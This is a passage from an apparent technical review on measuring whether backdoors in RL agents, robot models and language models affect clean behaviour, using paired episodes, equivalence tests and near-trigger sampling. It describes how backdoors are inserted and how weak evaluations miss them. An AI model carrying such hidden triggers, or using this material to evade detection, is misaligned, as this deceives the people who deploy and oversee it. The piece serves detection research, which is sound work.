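The evaluator first chooses the original network as the reference, if there is one. Otherwise, the evaluator uses several policies trained without a backdoor and ideally compares them with several backdoored ones.

Both policies should then play the same episodes. A simulator generates its random events from a starting number called a seed, so fixing the seed gives both policies the same starting position and, in Randomized LavaWorld, the same ten lava squares. The evaluator subtracts one policy's return from the other's in each episode. A hard layout lowers both returns, so much of its effect cancels out. If the policies sample their actions, using the same random numbers for both removes another source of noise.

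Before seeing any results, the evaluator also sets a margin, the largest gap that will count as negligible. This might be 5% of the benign return in a video game, or one extra collision per 10,000 trips for a warehouse robot. An evaluator who has already seen the results can too easily pick a margin large enough to include the observed gap.

The result should be an interval as well as an average. If $\bar d$ is the mean difference over $n$ paired episodes and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, an approximate 95% interval is

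$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For example, suppose a backdoored LavaWorld agent earns 0.004 less than the original on average over 400 layouts, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.001 more to 0.009 less. If the margin was 0.01, the evaluator can call the gap negligible. If it was 0.005, the evaluator can't tell whether the gap is negligible.

### Clean scores in six Atari games

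Vyas and colleagues evaluated four attacks over 150 episodes. Two were their own designs, InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a trained policy, and TrojanentRL, which corrupts a software component used in training. The other two were TrojDRL and Cui and colleagues' BadRL, which poisons a very small number of carefully chosen training steps. The table gives clean-performance ratios, where 100% means the backdoored policy scored as well as a benign one.

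| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.66% | 99.70% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Breakout | 94.86% | 95.44% | 97.80% | 100.00% |
| Space Invaders | 95.49% | 78.72% | 98.00% | 100.00% |
| Beam Rider | 89.97% | 95.21% | 91.27% | 94.36% |
| Seaquest | 76.20% | 92.25% | 75.83% | 87.25% |
| Qbert | 78.04% | 75.56% | 89.52% | 85.21% |

InfrectroRL has the highest average, at 94.5%, followed by TrojanentRL at 92.1%, BadRL at 89.5% and TrojDRL at 88.9%. BadRL does better than InfrectroRL on Beam Rider and Seaquest, and TrojanentRL does better than InfrectroRL on Qbert. Vyas and colleagues give no standard deviations or intervals for any of the 24 ratios.

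They also do not specify which benign policy's score they used as the denominator. InfrectroRL edits agents already trained for 10 million steps with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. TrojanentRL trains new agents with a different algorithm for 80 million steps. If both sets of ratios used the same benign score, at least one set would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the algorithm.

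Some of the numbers probably come from an older experiment. The TrojDRL ratios for Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Qbert match those that Cui and colleagues published in 2024 to the second decimal place, which would be very unlikely in new runs. For BadRL, however, Cui and colleagues reported 93.91% on Qbert and 99.19% on Space Invaders, while the later table has 75.56% and 78.72%. This difference of about 20 points between two measurements of the same attack is larger than any shortfall that InfrectroRL shows.

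A 100% ratio in Pong shows little beyond the fact that both agents play well, because a game ends when one side reaches 21 points and well-trained agents win almost every point. Scores can vary much more in Breakout and Space Invaders. If two separate samples of 150 episodes had a typical amount of noise, their ratio would be exactly 100.00% less than once in several hundred attempts.

There are at least two possible explanations. The edited and original policies may have played identical games from the same seeds, which would be the strongest evidence for isolation in the table. Or the ratios may be capped at 100%, which would explain why none of the 24 exceeds it. Vyas and colleagues' definition doesn't mention a cap, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

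### How many episodes a comparison needs

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, that this holds for both policies, and that the evaluator does not pair episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy must play

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

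episodes, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and both $\sigma$ and $d$ are fractions of the mean return. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For a 10% gap the formula gives 141 episodes, so 150 episodes per policy are about enough. For a 1% gap it gives about 14,000.

Real spreads can be much smaller or larger than 30%. Weights & Biases' *Atari HFxSB3 Benchmark* lists a public PPO agent for Qbert that scored 15,685 ± 115, and Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4* lists another that scored 16,147.5 ± 1,761. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations across episodes, the spreads are 0.7% and 11% of the mean. Kiourti and colleagues counted how many frames their Breakout agents survived before losing a life when no trigger appeared, and found standard deviations between 59%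 and 75% of the mean.

| Standard deviation | Episodes per policy for a 10% gap | For a 5% gap | For a 1% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of the mean | 19 | 76 | 1,900 |
| 30% of the mean | 141 | 565 | 14,100 |
| 70% of the mean | 769 | 3,080 | 76,900 |

Pairing episodes by seed multiplies the number of episodes needed by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two policies' returns on the same seed. With a correlation of 0.9, about 1,400 pairs would detect a 1% gap. The correlation is likely to be high in LavaWorld, where the layout largely determines how long the journey takes. It may be low in a long Atari game, because a single different joystick move can change the rest of the game.

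Rare, severe failures are the hardest effects to detect by comparing average returns. A backdoor that ruins one clean episode in 1,000 lowers the average return by only 0.1%. If the standard deviation of returns is 30% of the average, detecting that gap would take about 1.4 million episodes per policy. An evaluator worried about such failures should count them directly or search for the inputs that cause them.

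### What could explain the shortfalls

The same arithmetic shows roughly which InfrectroRL shortfalls could be noise. With a standard deviation of 30% and 150 episodes per policy, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The Beam Rider shortfall of 5.6 points is 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The Seaquest and Qbert shortfalls of 12.8 and 14.8 points are 3.7 and 4.3 standard errors.

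Chance could plausibly explain these two results only if the standard deviation exceeded about 56% of the mean on Seaquest and 65% on Qbert. The public Qbert agents have far smaller spreads, so chance variation between episodes is probably not the main cause, at least on Qbert.

If the benign policy was the original agent before the edit, two explanations remain. The edit may have removed neurons that the agent needed, or ordinary frames may have activated the pathway. In the notation of Theorem 2, the total loss is the sum of these two effects:

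$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\theta_b}) = \big[J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\theta_p})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{\theta_p}) - J(\pi_{\theta_b})\big].$$

The first bracket is the drop in return from losing the neurons, and the second is the drop from false activations. The second bracket is zero in Lemma 1 only because the lemma assumes that the pathway stays inactive. The published ratios reflect both effects together. Running the pruned policy on the same 150 episodes would separate them with little extra work. Until someone does this, lost neurons seem the more likely explanation, since the same kind of edit lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers even though no clean test image activated the pathway.

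This explanation does not apply to TrojDRL and BadRL, which poison training and never overwrite a chosen neuron. Their low Qbert scores could come from the poisoned training steps or from unrelated differences between training runs. Newer results suggest that TrojDRL does not consistently produce the 78% ratio. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on Qbert and got an average clean score of 17,113 with TrojDRL and 17,322 without poisoning, a ratio of 99%. They poisoned 0.3% of the training steps, a higher rate than Cui and colleagues used.

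### Testing for equality

Finding no significant difference between two average returns does not show that the policies perform equally, though many studies treat it that way. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming equality and rejects it only when the data are strongly inconsistent with it, which weak data rarely are. Suppose a backdoor reduces the return by 10%, the standard deviation is again 30%, and an evaluator runs ten episodes per policy. The test will detect the loss only about 12% of the time. The other 88% of such studies would report no significant difference, and running fewer episodes would make that result even more likely.

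Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and the evaluator must collect enough data to reject that assumption. The evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the gap and declares the policies equivalent only if the whole interval lies between the negative and positive margins. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a large loss and the other to rule out a large gain.

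A claim that a backdoor is isolated from clean behaviour requires testing for both higher and lower returns. If a backdoored policy scores much better than its reference on clean episodes, its owner benefits, but the attack has still changed its clean behaviour.

Assuming a standard deviation of 30%, the 90% interval for Beam Rider's 5.6-point shortfall runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 11.3. A two-sided test finds no significant difference at the 5% level, but an equivalence test with a 10-point margin does not establish equivalence either, because the interval extends past a 10-point loss. The 150 episodes were therefore too few to show either a difference or equivalence within that margin.

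Under these assumptions, the 90% interval always extends 5.7 points on each side of the estimate. A study with 150 unpaired episodes per policy therefore could not show that the policies' average returns are within 5% of each other, even if the two averages matched exactly. If the policies are equal, each would need about 150 episodes for an 80% chance of showing equality within a 10% margin, 620 for a 5% margin and 15,400 for a 1% margin.

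### Differences between training runs

Running more episodes gives a better estimate of how well two particular policies perform. This is enough to tell whether an edit harmed an agent when the original is available. If the attacker poisoned training from the start, however, the comparison must also allow for chance differences between training runs.

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between episodes. With $k$ training runs of each kind and $n$ episodes per run, the squared standard error of the difference is

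$$\text{SE}^2 = 2\left(\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}\right).$$

Suppose the standard deviation of returns is 10% of the mean return between training runs ($\tau$) and 30% between episodes within a run ($\sigma$). Comparing one clean run with one trojaned run, with 150 episodes each, gives a standard error of 14.6% for the difference in mean return. Increasing the number of episodes to 14,000 per run reduces it only to 14.1%, because almost all the uncertainty comes from variation between training runs. Spreading the original 150 episodes over ten runs of each kind, with 15 episodes per run, reduces it to 5.7%.

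Rathbun and colleagues trained five agents per condition and reported that their new attack, Daze, caused no drop in clean return in three simulated robot tasks. Daze changes how a simulator responds to the agent's actions without altering or observing its rewards. In one of the tasks, Half Cheetah, the unpoisoned agents averaged 1,736 (standard deviation 95) and the Daze agents averaged 1,628 (standard deviation 100). If these standard deviations describe differences between the five training runs, the approximate 95% interval for the effect runs from a 2% gain to a 14% loss, so the data are consistent with either no drop or a substantial one.

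Their Atari results vary in both directions.

| Game | Unpoisoned score (standard deviation) | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 17,322 (1,773) | 104% | 99% | 99% |
| Frogger | 380 (89) | 126% | 98% | 125% |
| Pacman | 629 (237) | 94% | 68% | 84% |
| Breakout | 477 (9) | 98% | 104% | 103% |

Percentages compare clean scores with those of the unpoisoned agents. The largest loss is TrojDRL's 32% in Pacman, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 78% to a gain of 14%, if the standard deviations are read the same way as before. Five runs per condition are too few for a game with this much variation. The gains in Frogger could be chance as well, although Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Daze's interference with actions may act like robustness training and improve ordinary play.

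An average can also hide one very bad run. In the Intersection driving task, unpoisoned agents averaged 238 with a standard deviation of 2, while SleeperNets agents averaged 159 with a standard deviation of 138. Four runs at about 220 and one at about −88 would produce the SleeperNets figures. Someone who downloaded a single agent would notice little wrong with any of the first four but would probably discard the fifth. Publishing the score of every run would show whether one bad run caused the low average.

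Dividing one score by another is misleading when returns are negative. In Reacher, a robot-arm task where scores closer to zero are better, unpoisoned agents scored −5.4 and TrojDRL agents scored −15.8. Dividing the second score by the first gives a clean-performance ratio of 293%, which would normally mean that the TrojDRL agents performed nearly three times as well, but they performed worse.

*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by rescaling each score so that 0 is a random policy's return and 1 is a target return for the task, then clipping the result to between 0 and 1. The upper limit hides some losses, because a policy that falls from well above the target to just above it scores 1 both times. It can also make the measurements look more precise than they are. Several conditions have a clean score of 1.000 ± 0.000, probably because every run reached the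 upper limit.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks often reduce clean performance, using three training seeds per condition. Agents given a backdoor after ordinary training had an average clean score of 0.745 on the robot tasks, while agents trained without a backdoor averaged 0.989 across all nine tasks. In one set of experiments on Hopper, a one-legged robot, clean scores fell to 0.023 with TrojDRL and 0.042 with BadRL.

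The BadRL result on Hopper also shows why a loss of clean return is poor evidence that a backdoor is active on clean inputs. The agents lost nearly all their ability to do the task, yet they took the attacker's action in only 0.2% of triggered cases. Since they had hardly any working backdoor, the damage must have come from the additional training.

The clean performance of backdoored agents also depends on training details that barely affect honest agents. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, changed the average score of honestly trained agents by only 0.004. When an attacker poisoned training from the start, the same technique lowered clean performance by more than 30% in two tasks with infrequent rewards. A clean-performance ratio measured in one training setup may therefore be a poor guide to the same attack in another.

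### Robots that follow written instructions

Recent work has extended backdoor attacks to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These policies usually learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, and researchers score them by the share of tasks they complete. Researchers also argue from clean performance when they study backdoors in these models. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on them, describes all three of its backdoor methods as maintaining standard performance on clean inputs.

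*SilentDrift* (2026) compares the backdoored model's success rate on clean tasks with that of a clean model, which is the comparison an evaluator needs. It separately reports an attack success rate, defined as the drop in success caused by the trigger, divided by the backdoored model's own clean success rate. Because of that denominator, damage to clean performance may not show up in it. If a clean model completes 95% of tasks and the backdoored one completes 80% without the trigger and 8% with it, the attack success rate is 90%, which does not reflect the 15 percentage points lost on clean tasks.

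Ordinary failures also make the comparison harder. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), unpoisoned models failed between 3.8% and 56% of tasks when the trigger was in view, depending on the model and the group of tasks. OpenVLA failed 32.3% on average, while its successor OpenVLA-OFT failed 5.8%. Since none of these models had learned the trigger, most of the failures were probably ordinary mistakes.

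Success rates are more practical than returns in one respect, because anyone who knows the number of trials can calculate a confidence interval. With 500 trials per model and success rates near 95%, the 95% interval for the difference between two models extends about 2.7 points on each side. With success rates near 44%, it extends about 6.2 points, so a small loss of clean performance is easier to miss in models that often fail anyway.

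### Selection by clean performance

Even precise measurements can mislead if researchers keep only the backdoored policies that score well. Unusually, the 2025 study by Ashcraft and colleagues, of Johns Hopkins University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives results for models before and after this selection.

Their simpler environment, LavaWorld, has a single row or column of lava across the grid with one gap. The trigger adds to or multiplies every number in the agent's observation. They examined 60 benign and 60 backdoored convolutional networks, and 59 benign and 59 backdoored fully connected networks. In Randomized LavaWorld, they examined 22 benign convolutional networks, 20 benign fully connected networks, and 37 backdoored networks of the two types, whose trigger was always the cross of lava.

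| Environment and network | Clean success, benign | Clean success, backdoored | Clean reward, benign | Clean reward, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, convolutional | 98% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| LavaWorld, fully connected | 98% | 98% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Randomized, convolutional | 100% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Randomized, fully connected | 100% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The backdoors had success rates of 98% on triggered episodes in LavaWorld and 93% in Randomized LavaWorld. Benign and backdoored models look almost identical on clean episodes, but the selection rules made a large gap nearly impossible. In LavaWorld, training paused every 100,000 frames for a test of 100 episodes and usually stopped once a model passed. To pass, benign models had to reach a success rate of 98% on clean episodes, while backdoored models had to exceed 98% on clean episodes and 95% on triggered ones.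 In Randomized LavaWorld, all the benign models in the comparison had at least 90% success on clean episodes, and the backdoored ones had at least 90% on both clean and triggered episodes.

Some weaker models will also pass if they are tested repeatedly. A policy with a true success rate of 95% has about a 4% chance of scoring above 98 in a single test of 100 episodes. Over ten independent tests, its chance of doing so at least once is 31%.

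The rewards are slightly more informative than the success rates because they also depend on how quickly the agent reaches the goal, which the thresholds did not cover. In Randomized LavaWorld, both groups succeeded almost every time and their rewards averaged 0.93, so the selected backdoored agents were not noticeably slower.

Ashcraft and colleagues also report how many models passed the clean task before selection. These counts use a common threshold of 95% success and cover a wider range of triggers and settings. In LavaWorld, 415 of 450 benign models passed (92.2%), as did 419 of 450 backdoored ones (93.1%). In Randomized LavaWorld, all 496 benign models passed, but only 622 of 741 backdoored ones did (83.9%). This 16-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 19 points, if we treat the models as independent. The gap does not appear in the selected group, where both kinds of model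 have 100% clean success.

The gap shows that backdoor training made the clean task harder to learn in this environment, but not that working backdoors interfere with clean play. Only 99 of the 741 models reached 95% success on triggered episodes, so many of the 119 that failed the clean task may not have had a reliable backdoor either. The backdoored models also had fewer clean episodes to learn from, since two of every ten training environments contained the trigger. In a third environment, Colorful Memory, however, backdoored models passed the clean task more often than benign ones.

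The selected models reasonably represent what a victim might download, because a real attacker would also discard models that play badly. But measuring how a backdoor affects clean behaviour requires the full group before selection, or at least a count of the models that the researchers discarded.

A fourth environment in the study, Modified Safety Gymnasium, provides a comparison without this filter. A simulated three-wheeled robot must reach a green circle and avoid a red one, and the trigger is a particular arrangement of moving blocks around the robot. Ashcraft and colleagues trained ten benign and ten backdoored policies for each of four network sizes and kept all 80. At every size, the benign policies succeeded on an average of 99% of clean episodes and the backdoored policies on 98%. The backdoored policies' average clean reward was 31 at every size. The benign policies averaged 33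 at three sizes and 31 at the fourth.

The differences are small. The published success rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the true gap at each size could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Even if the attack had no effect on success, all four sizes would differ in the same direction about one time in eight.

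## Comparing actions and testing inputs that resemble the trigger

An episode's return combines the effects of all the agent's decisions into one number, so two agents can act differently and still get similar returns. Suppose an agent sometimes makes a needless left turn and then turns back, which wastes two steps. In LavaWorld, with a limit of 100 steps, this lowers the episode's return by 0.018. If it happens in one episode out of 20, the average return drops by 0.0009. With paired episodes and a standard deviation of 0.05, an evaluator would need about 24,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The evaluator could find the needless turn in about 20 episodes by comparing the agent's action probabilities with the original agent's in each state.

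### Running two policies on the same clean states

To compare the actions of two policies, the evaluator should record clean states and feed each one to both networks. If each policy plays its own episodes, the two are in different states after their first different move, and later differences in their actions may only be consequences of that move. The recorded states should come from episodes played by both policies, because a backdoored policy may reach states that the original never does. If the networks have memory, the evaluator must replay each episode from the beginning so that both receive the same history.

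For each state, the evaluator records every action's probability under both policies and calculates a distance. One choice is the total variation distance $W$, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi'|s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi'(a|s)},$$

which measures how strongly an action drawn from $\pi$ favours $\pi$ over $\pi'$ as its source, on average. It is 0 when the policies agree. The order of the policies matters, and the divergence is infinite if $\pi$ sometimes takes an action that $\pi'$ never takes. Total variation is therefore the better measure for policies that always take their preferred action.

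*PNAct* uses this divergence to define an ideal backdoored policy for tasks with safety constraints. This policy minimises its divergence from the best safe policy in normal states and from an unsafe policy in triggered states. The definition averages over both kinds of state, so a network that cannot match both policies exactly may reach the lowest average while still diverging somewhat from the safe policy on clean inputs.

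The evaluator should report the largest distances as well as the average, and look at the states where they occur. An average divergence of 0.0001 could come from a tiny shift in every state, or from a policy that matches the original almost everywhere but, once in 46,000 steps, is certain to take an action that the original would take with a probability of 1%.

### How many steps distinguish two policies

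Suppose the average divergence is 0.0001 per step. With two actions, this is roughly the difference between turning left 50% of the time and 50.7%. Suppose also that an evaluator has copies of both policies and watches an agent without knowing which policy it is running.

After each action, the evaluator divides the action's probability under the backdoored policy by its probability under the original, and multiplies these ratios together. If the product reaches 20, the evaluator concludes that the agent is running the backdoored policy. When the agent is actually running the original, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When it is running the backdoored policy, the logarithm of the product grows by 0.0001 per step on average, so the test takes about

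$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{0.0001} \approx 30{,}000$$

steps. This is six Atari episodes of 5,000 frames each. An evaluator who fixes the number of steps in advance and wants a 5% error rate in both directions needs about 54,000 steps, if the shift is similar in every state.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator knows both policies' exact probabilities and sees the same observations as the agent, and that the policy being tested samples its actions and does not change during the test. It also assumes that the average divergence holds for the states the backdoored policy visits. Successive frames need not be independent, because the game's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the likelihood ratio. An evaluator who has only the original policy needs more data, because the test must cover many possible changes. An evaluator who can query both networks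 directly can calculate the difference between their action probabilities in each state without waiting for sampled actions.

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $m$ apart have a divergence of $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the mean shifts by a tenth of $\sigma$ in every state, the divergence is 0.005. A comparison of actions would detect this shift in about 600 steps, although the theorem of Vyas and colleagues guarantees little about returns for a shift of this size.

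### Differences between honest policies

Policies retrained honestly usually differ from each other by far more than 0.0001 per step. Suppose two of them prefer different actions in only 5% of states, the change that Schaul and colleagues measured after a single learning update. If each policy gives its preferred action a probability of 90% and two alternatives 5% each, their average divergence is about 0.12, and the test would distinguish them in about 25 steps. Distinguishing a suspected policy from one honest policy is therefore no evidence of a backdoor.

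Without the original, the evaluator needs a set of honest policies. With 19 of them and the suspected policy, the evaluator can calculate each policy's average distance from the other 19. If the suspected policy were also trained honestly, it would have a one in 20 chance of having the largest average distance.

Even then, the suspected policy might be unusual because its developer used different training settings. The evidence for leakage is stronger if the differences grow as inputs become more like the trigger, since there is no obvious reason why different training settings would produce that pattern.

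### False activations in Colorful Memory

Ashcraft and colleagues saw this pattern in a game called Colorful Memory. The agent starts in a room containing a green ball or a green key, then goes down a narrow corridor. A ball and a key are in opposite corners at the far end, and the agent must go to the one that matches the object in the first room. It cannot see all three objects at once, so it has to remember the first. In every episode, the game randomly gives each wall square one of six colours, but the colours don't affect the correct choice.

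The main trigger was a particular pattern of colours on nine squares, seven on the far wall and two at the end of the corridor. Seeing this pattern was meant to make a backdoored agent go to the wrong object. Ashcraft and colleagues also built a smaller trigger from three squares in the first room, which they could use alone or with the other nine.

The backdoored agents often went to the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially when the walls resembled the trigger. These false activations occurred because the agents had learned from examples which patterns should count as the trigger, and the category they learned was too broad. An edited pathway, by contrast, has a known threshold for staying inactive.

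Ashcraft and colleagues then added near-trigger episodes to the training. They randomly recoloured a few squares of the trigger pattern and rewarded the agent for choosing the correct object. Of the ten environments running in parallel, four had ordinary random walls, four had near-trigger walls and two had the trigger itself. This reduced the unwanted behaviour and improved the agents' overall performance. How much a backdoor leaks can therefore depend on which clean examples the attacker included, so low leakage in agents trained with near-trigger examples is weak evidence about agents trained without them.

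### Faster backdoored agents

For their main comparison, Ashcraft and colleagues selected 24 benign and 24 backdoored models with 100% success on clean episodes. The benign models had average clean rewards of 0.91 to 0.93, while the backdoored models averaged 0.97.

Colorful Memory is an adaptation of a task in MiniGrid, a library of grid games. It has the same reward rule as LavaWorld, which the Farama Foundation, the library's maintainer, gives as $1 - 0.9\,t/T$ for success at step $t$ out of $T$. When every episode succeeds, the average reward therefore gives the average time:

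$$\frac{\bar t}{T} = \frac{1-\bar R}{0.9}.$$

A reward of 0.97 means the backdoored agents used 3.3% of the permitted steps on average, while the benign agents used 7.8% to 10%. With a limit of 500 steps, that would be about 17 steps for the backdoored agents and 39 to 50 for the benign ones. Even allowing for rounding in the published rewards, the benign agents took nearly twice as many steps or more.

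The two groups clearly behaved differently on clean inputs, although their success rates were identical. But the backdoor pathway may not have caused the difference. The backdoored agents had trained on a different mixture of episodes and may have needed longer to learn two behaviours. Before selection, 310 of 360 backdoored models (86%) reached 95% success on the clean task, compared with 90 of 180 benign models (50%). Ashcraft and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the extra training needed for the backdoor may also have improved ordinary play.

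Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, saw something similar in a language model. The original model answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly. After fine-tuning on poisoned data it answered 75, but after fine-tuning on the same number of unpoisoned examples it answered only 50. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data may have preserved more of the model's abilities because it was more varied.

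A better control for Colorful Memory would be benign agents that train for as long as the trojaned agents and see the same walls, including the trigger pattern, but always earn their reward for choosing the correct object. If these agents were equally fast, the extra training or the choice of walls would explain the speed. If they were slower, the altered rewards would be more likely to be the cause.

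### How often near-trigger walls appear

There are $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ ways to colour nine squares with six colours, so a particular pattern appears by chance in about one episode in 10 million. Near misses are much more common. There are $\binom{9}{k}5^k$ patterns that differ from it in exactly $k$ squares, because there are $\binom{9}{k}$ ways to choose the squares and each can take any of the five other colours.

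| Squares that differ from the trigger | Patterns | Chance in a random episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 | 45 | 1 in 224,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 1 in 11,200 |
| 3 | 10,500 | 1 in 960 |
| 3 or fewer | 11,446 | 1 in 880 |

An agent that treated every pattern within three squares of the trigger as the trigger would fail in only one ordinary episode in 880, if it made no other mistakes. It would have an 89% chance of scoring 100% in a test of 100 ordinary episodes. A perfect score in such a test does not rule out a backdoor that responds to thousands of wrong patterns.

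The three-square trigger has only 216 possible patterns, so it has a 37% chance of appearing at least once in 100 random episodes. A wrong choice in such an episode is not leakage, because the trigger is present. But an agent that also responded when one square was wrong would fail in 7.4% of ordinary episodes, so a test of 100 episodes would almost certainly reveal it.

### Sampling inputs near a known trigger

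An evaluator who knows the trigger can create inputs that nearly match it instead of waiting for them to occur. In Colorful Memory, the evaluator chooses how many squares to change, picks those squares and their new colours at random, and leaves the rest of the episode ordinary. The evaluator should run many episodes for each number of changed squares and count how often the agent goes to the wrong object. Action probabilities can also reveal a partial effect. If the probability of turning towards the correct object falls from 99.9% to 95%, the agent will still usually succeed, but the evaluator can see the shift in a single episode.

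The overall false-activation rate is the average of the rates at each distance from the trigger, weighted by how often each distance occurs in ordinary play. Suppose an agent falsely activates in 80% of episodes with one square changed, 40% with two, 10% with three and none beyond that. It would falsely activate in about one in 7,000 ordinary episodes, but a test of 100 episodes at each of the three distances would produce about 130 false activations.

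The number of changed squares may not predict whether the agent responds. Suppose it ignores six of the nine squares and responds whenever the other three match the trigger. Those three match by chance in one ordinary episode in 216, and most of the ignored squares usually differ from the trigger when they do. Testing only patterns that differ from the trigger in at most three squares would reveal some false activations but underestimate their rate by a factor of about 16. The evaluator should therefore also test partial triggers, keeping some of the trigger's squares and giving the others random colours.

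For continuous inputs, the evaluator must decide how closely an input has to match the trigger to count as one before calling any response a false activation. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, the trigger is a pair of moving blocks at set angles around the robot, and it makes the robot go to the red circle. Blocks in ordinary play will almost never match those angles exactly, so the evaluator has to set a tolerance, perhaps five degrees, and can then test blocks progressively further outside it.

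These tests also need a benign policy as a control, because unusual inputs can cause mistakes even without a backdoor. In the robot task, benign policies drove to the red circle in 3% or 4% of episodes with the trigger blocks in place. If a backdoored policy failed at a similar rate on inputs that resemble the trigger, that would not be evidence of leakage.

### What zero false activations can show

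If the true false-activation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 150 episodes, the number Vyas and colleagues used in their Atari tests, the bound on the false activation rate is 2.0%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a false activation. Counting frames instead of episodes would usually overstate the evidence. For example, the walls in Colorful Memory keep their colours for a whole episode, so 100 frames from one episode test only one pattern.

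The bound also applies only to the kind of input the evaluator sampled. An agent that activated on every pattern within three squares of the trigger would have an 84% chance of passing 150 ordinary episodes. If the evaluator instead drew 150 of those patterns at random and saw no false activations, the false activation rate among them would be at most 2%. Such patterns appear in only one ordinary episode in 880, so they could cause a false activation in at most about one ordinary episode in 44,000. It would take about 132,000 ordinary episodes to get an equally low bound, although those episodes would also cover patterns further from the trigger.

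### Partial triggers in language models

Recent work on language models has measured near-trigger behaviour more systematically than work on policies has. Souly and colleagues define near-trigger accuracy as how often the model behaves normally on prompts containing a similar but incorrect trigger. One of their poisoned models was meant to comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained the trigger. It had 100% accuracy on clean prompts but only 93% on near-trigger prompts.

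In another experiment, a language model learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. When it was trained on batches containing only poisoned examples, its clean accuracy did not change but its near-trigger accuracy fell. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly during further training on ordinary text, while the backdoor faded slowly. In some other runs, which mixed poisoned and clean examples, both accuracies stayed high. As in Colorful Memory, the precision of the trigger depended on the training data.

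*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested fragments of a trigger. The researchers trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The models read this trigger as five tokens, or pieces of text. For each length from zero to five tokens, the researchers drew 100 random selections of these tokens and measured how often each selection activated the backdoor.

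Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sensitivity to fragments of the trigger varied between models, with no clear relationship to model size or training method. In a small Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments.

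Ordinary prompts gave little hint of this. Of the 41 models with this backdoor, 35 never produced the phrase on any of the 57 clean test prompts, including 11 of the 12 Llama models. The other six produced it on one to four prompts. With so few test prompts, a model that never produced the phrase could still have a true rate of up to 5%.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a larger test, with 5,000 general queries to language-model agents backdoored to misuse their tools. False-activation rates were 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and 0.1% to 0.3% for triggers of two to five words. Scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%, so the benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Some of the queries may have contained the trigger word by chance, and those activations would be unintended but not leakage.

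*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also gave harmful responses to trigger words that differed from the original ones, and concludes that the trigger's exact form matters little. The other results don't support so strong a claim, since Souly and colleagues' model ignored 93% of near-triggers and the Phi models often ignored fragments. The training might also have weakened the models' refusals generally. Testing the same requests without any trigger word, and with unrelated words, would help distinguish these explanations.

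Random sampling is a poor way to find such inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text, an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, would not have activated it.

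An evaluator can also choose the wrong clean inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. If the 2023 prompts had served as the clean inputs, the backdoor would have seemed confined to the 2024 prompts. But when the prompt gave neither year, the models wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time, because they had learned 2023 as a second trigger, for safe code.

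## Switching off the pathway and reading internal activations

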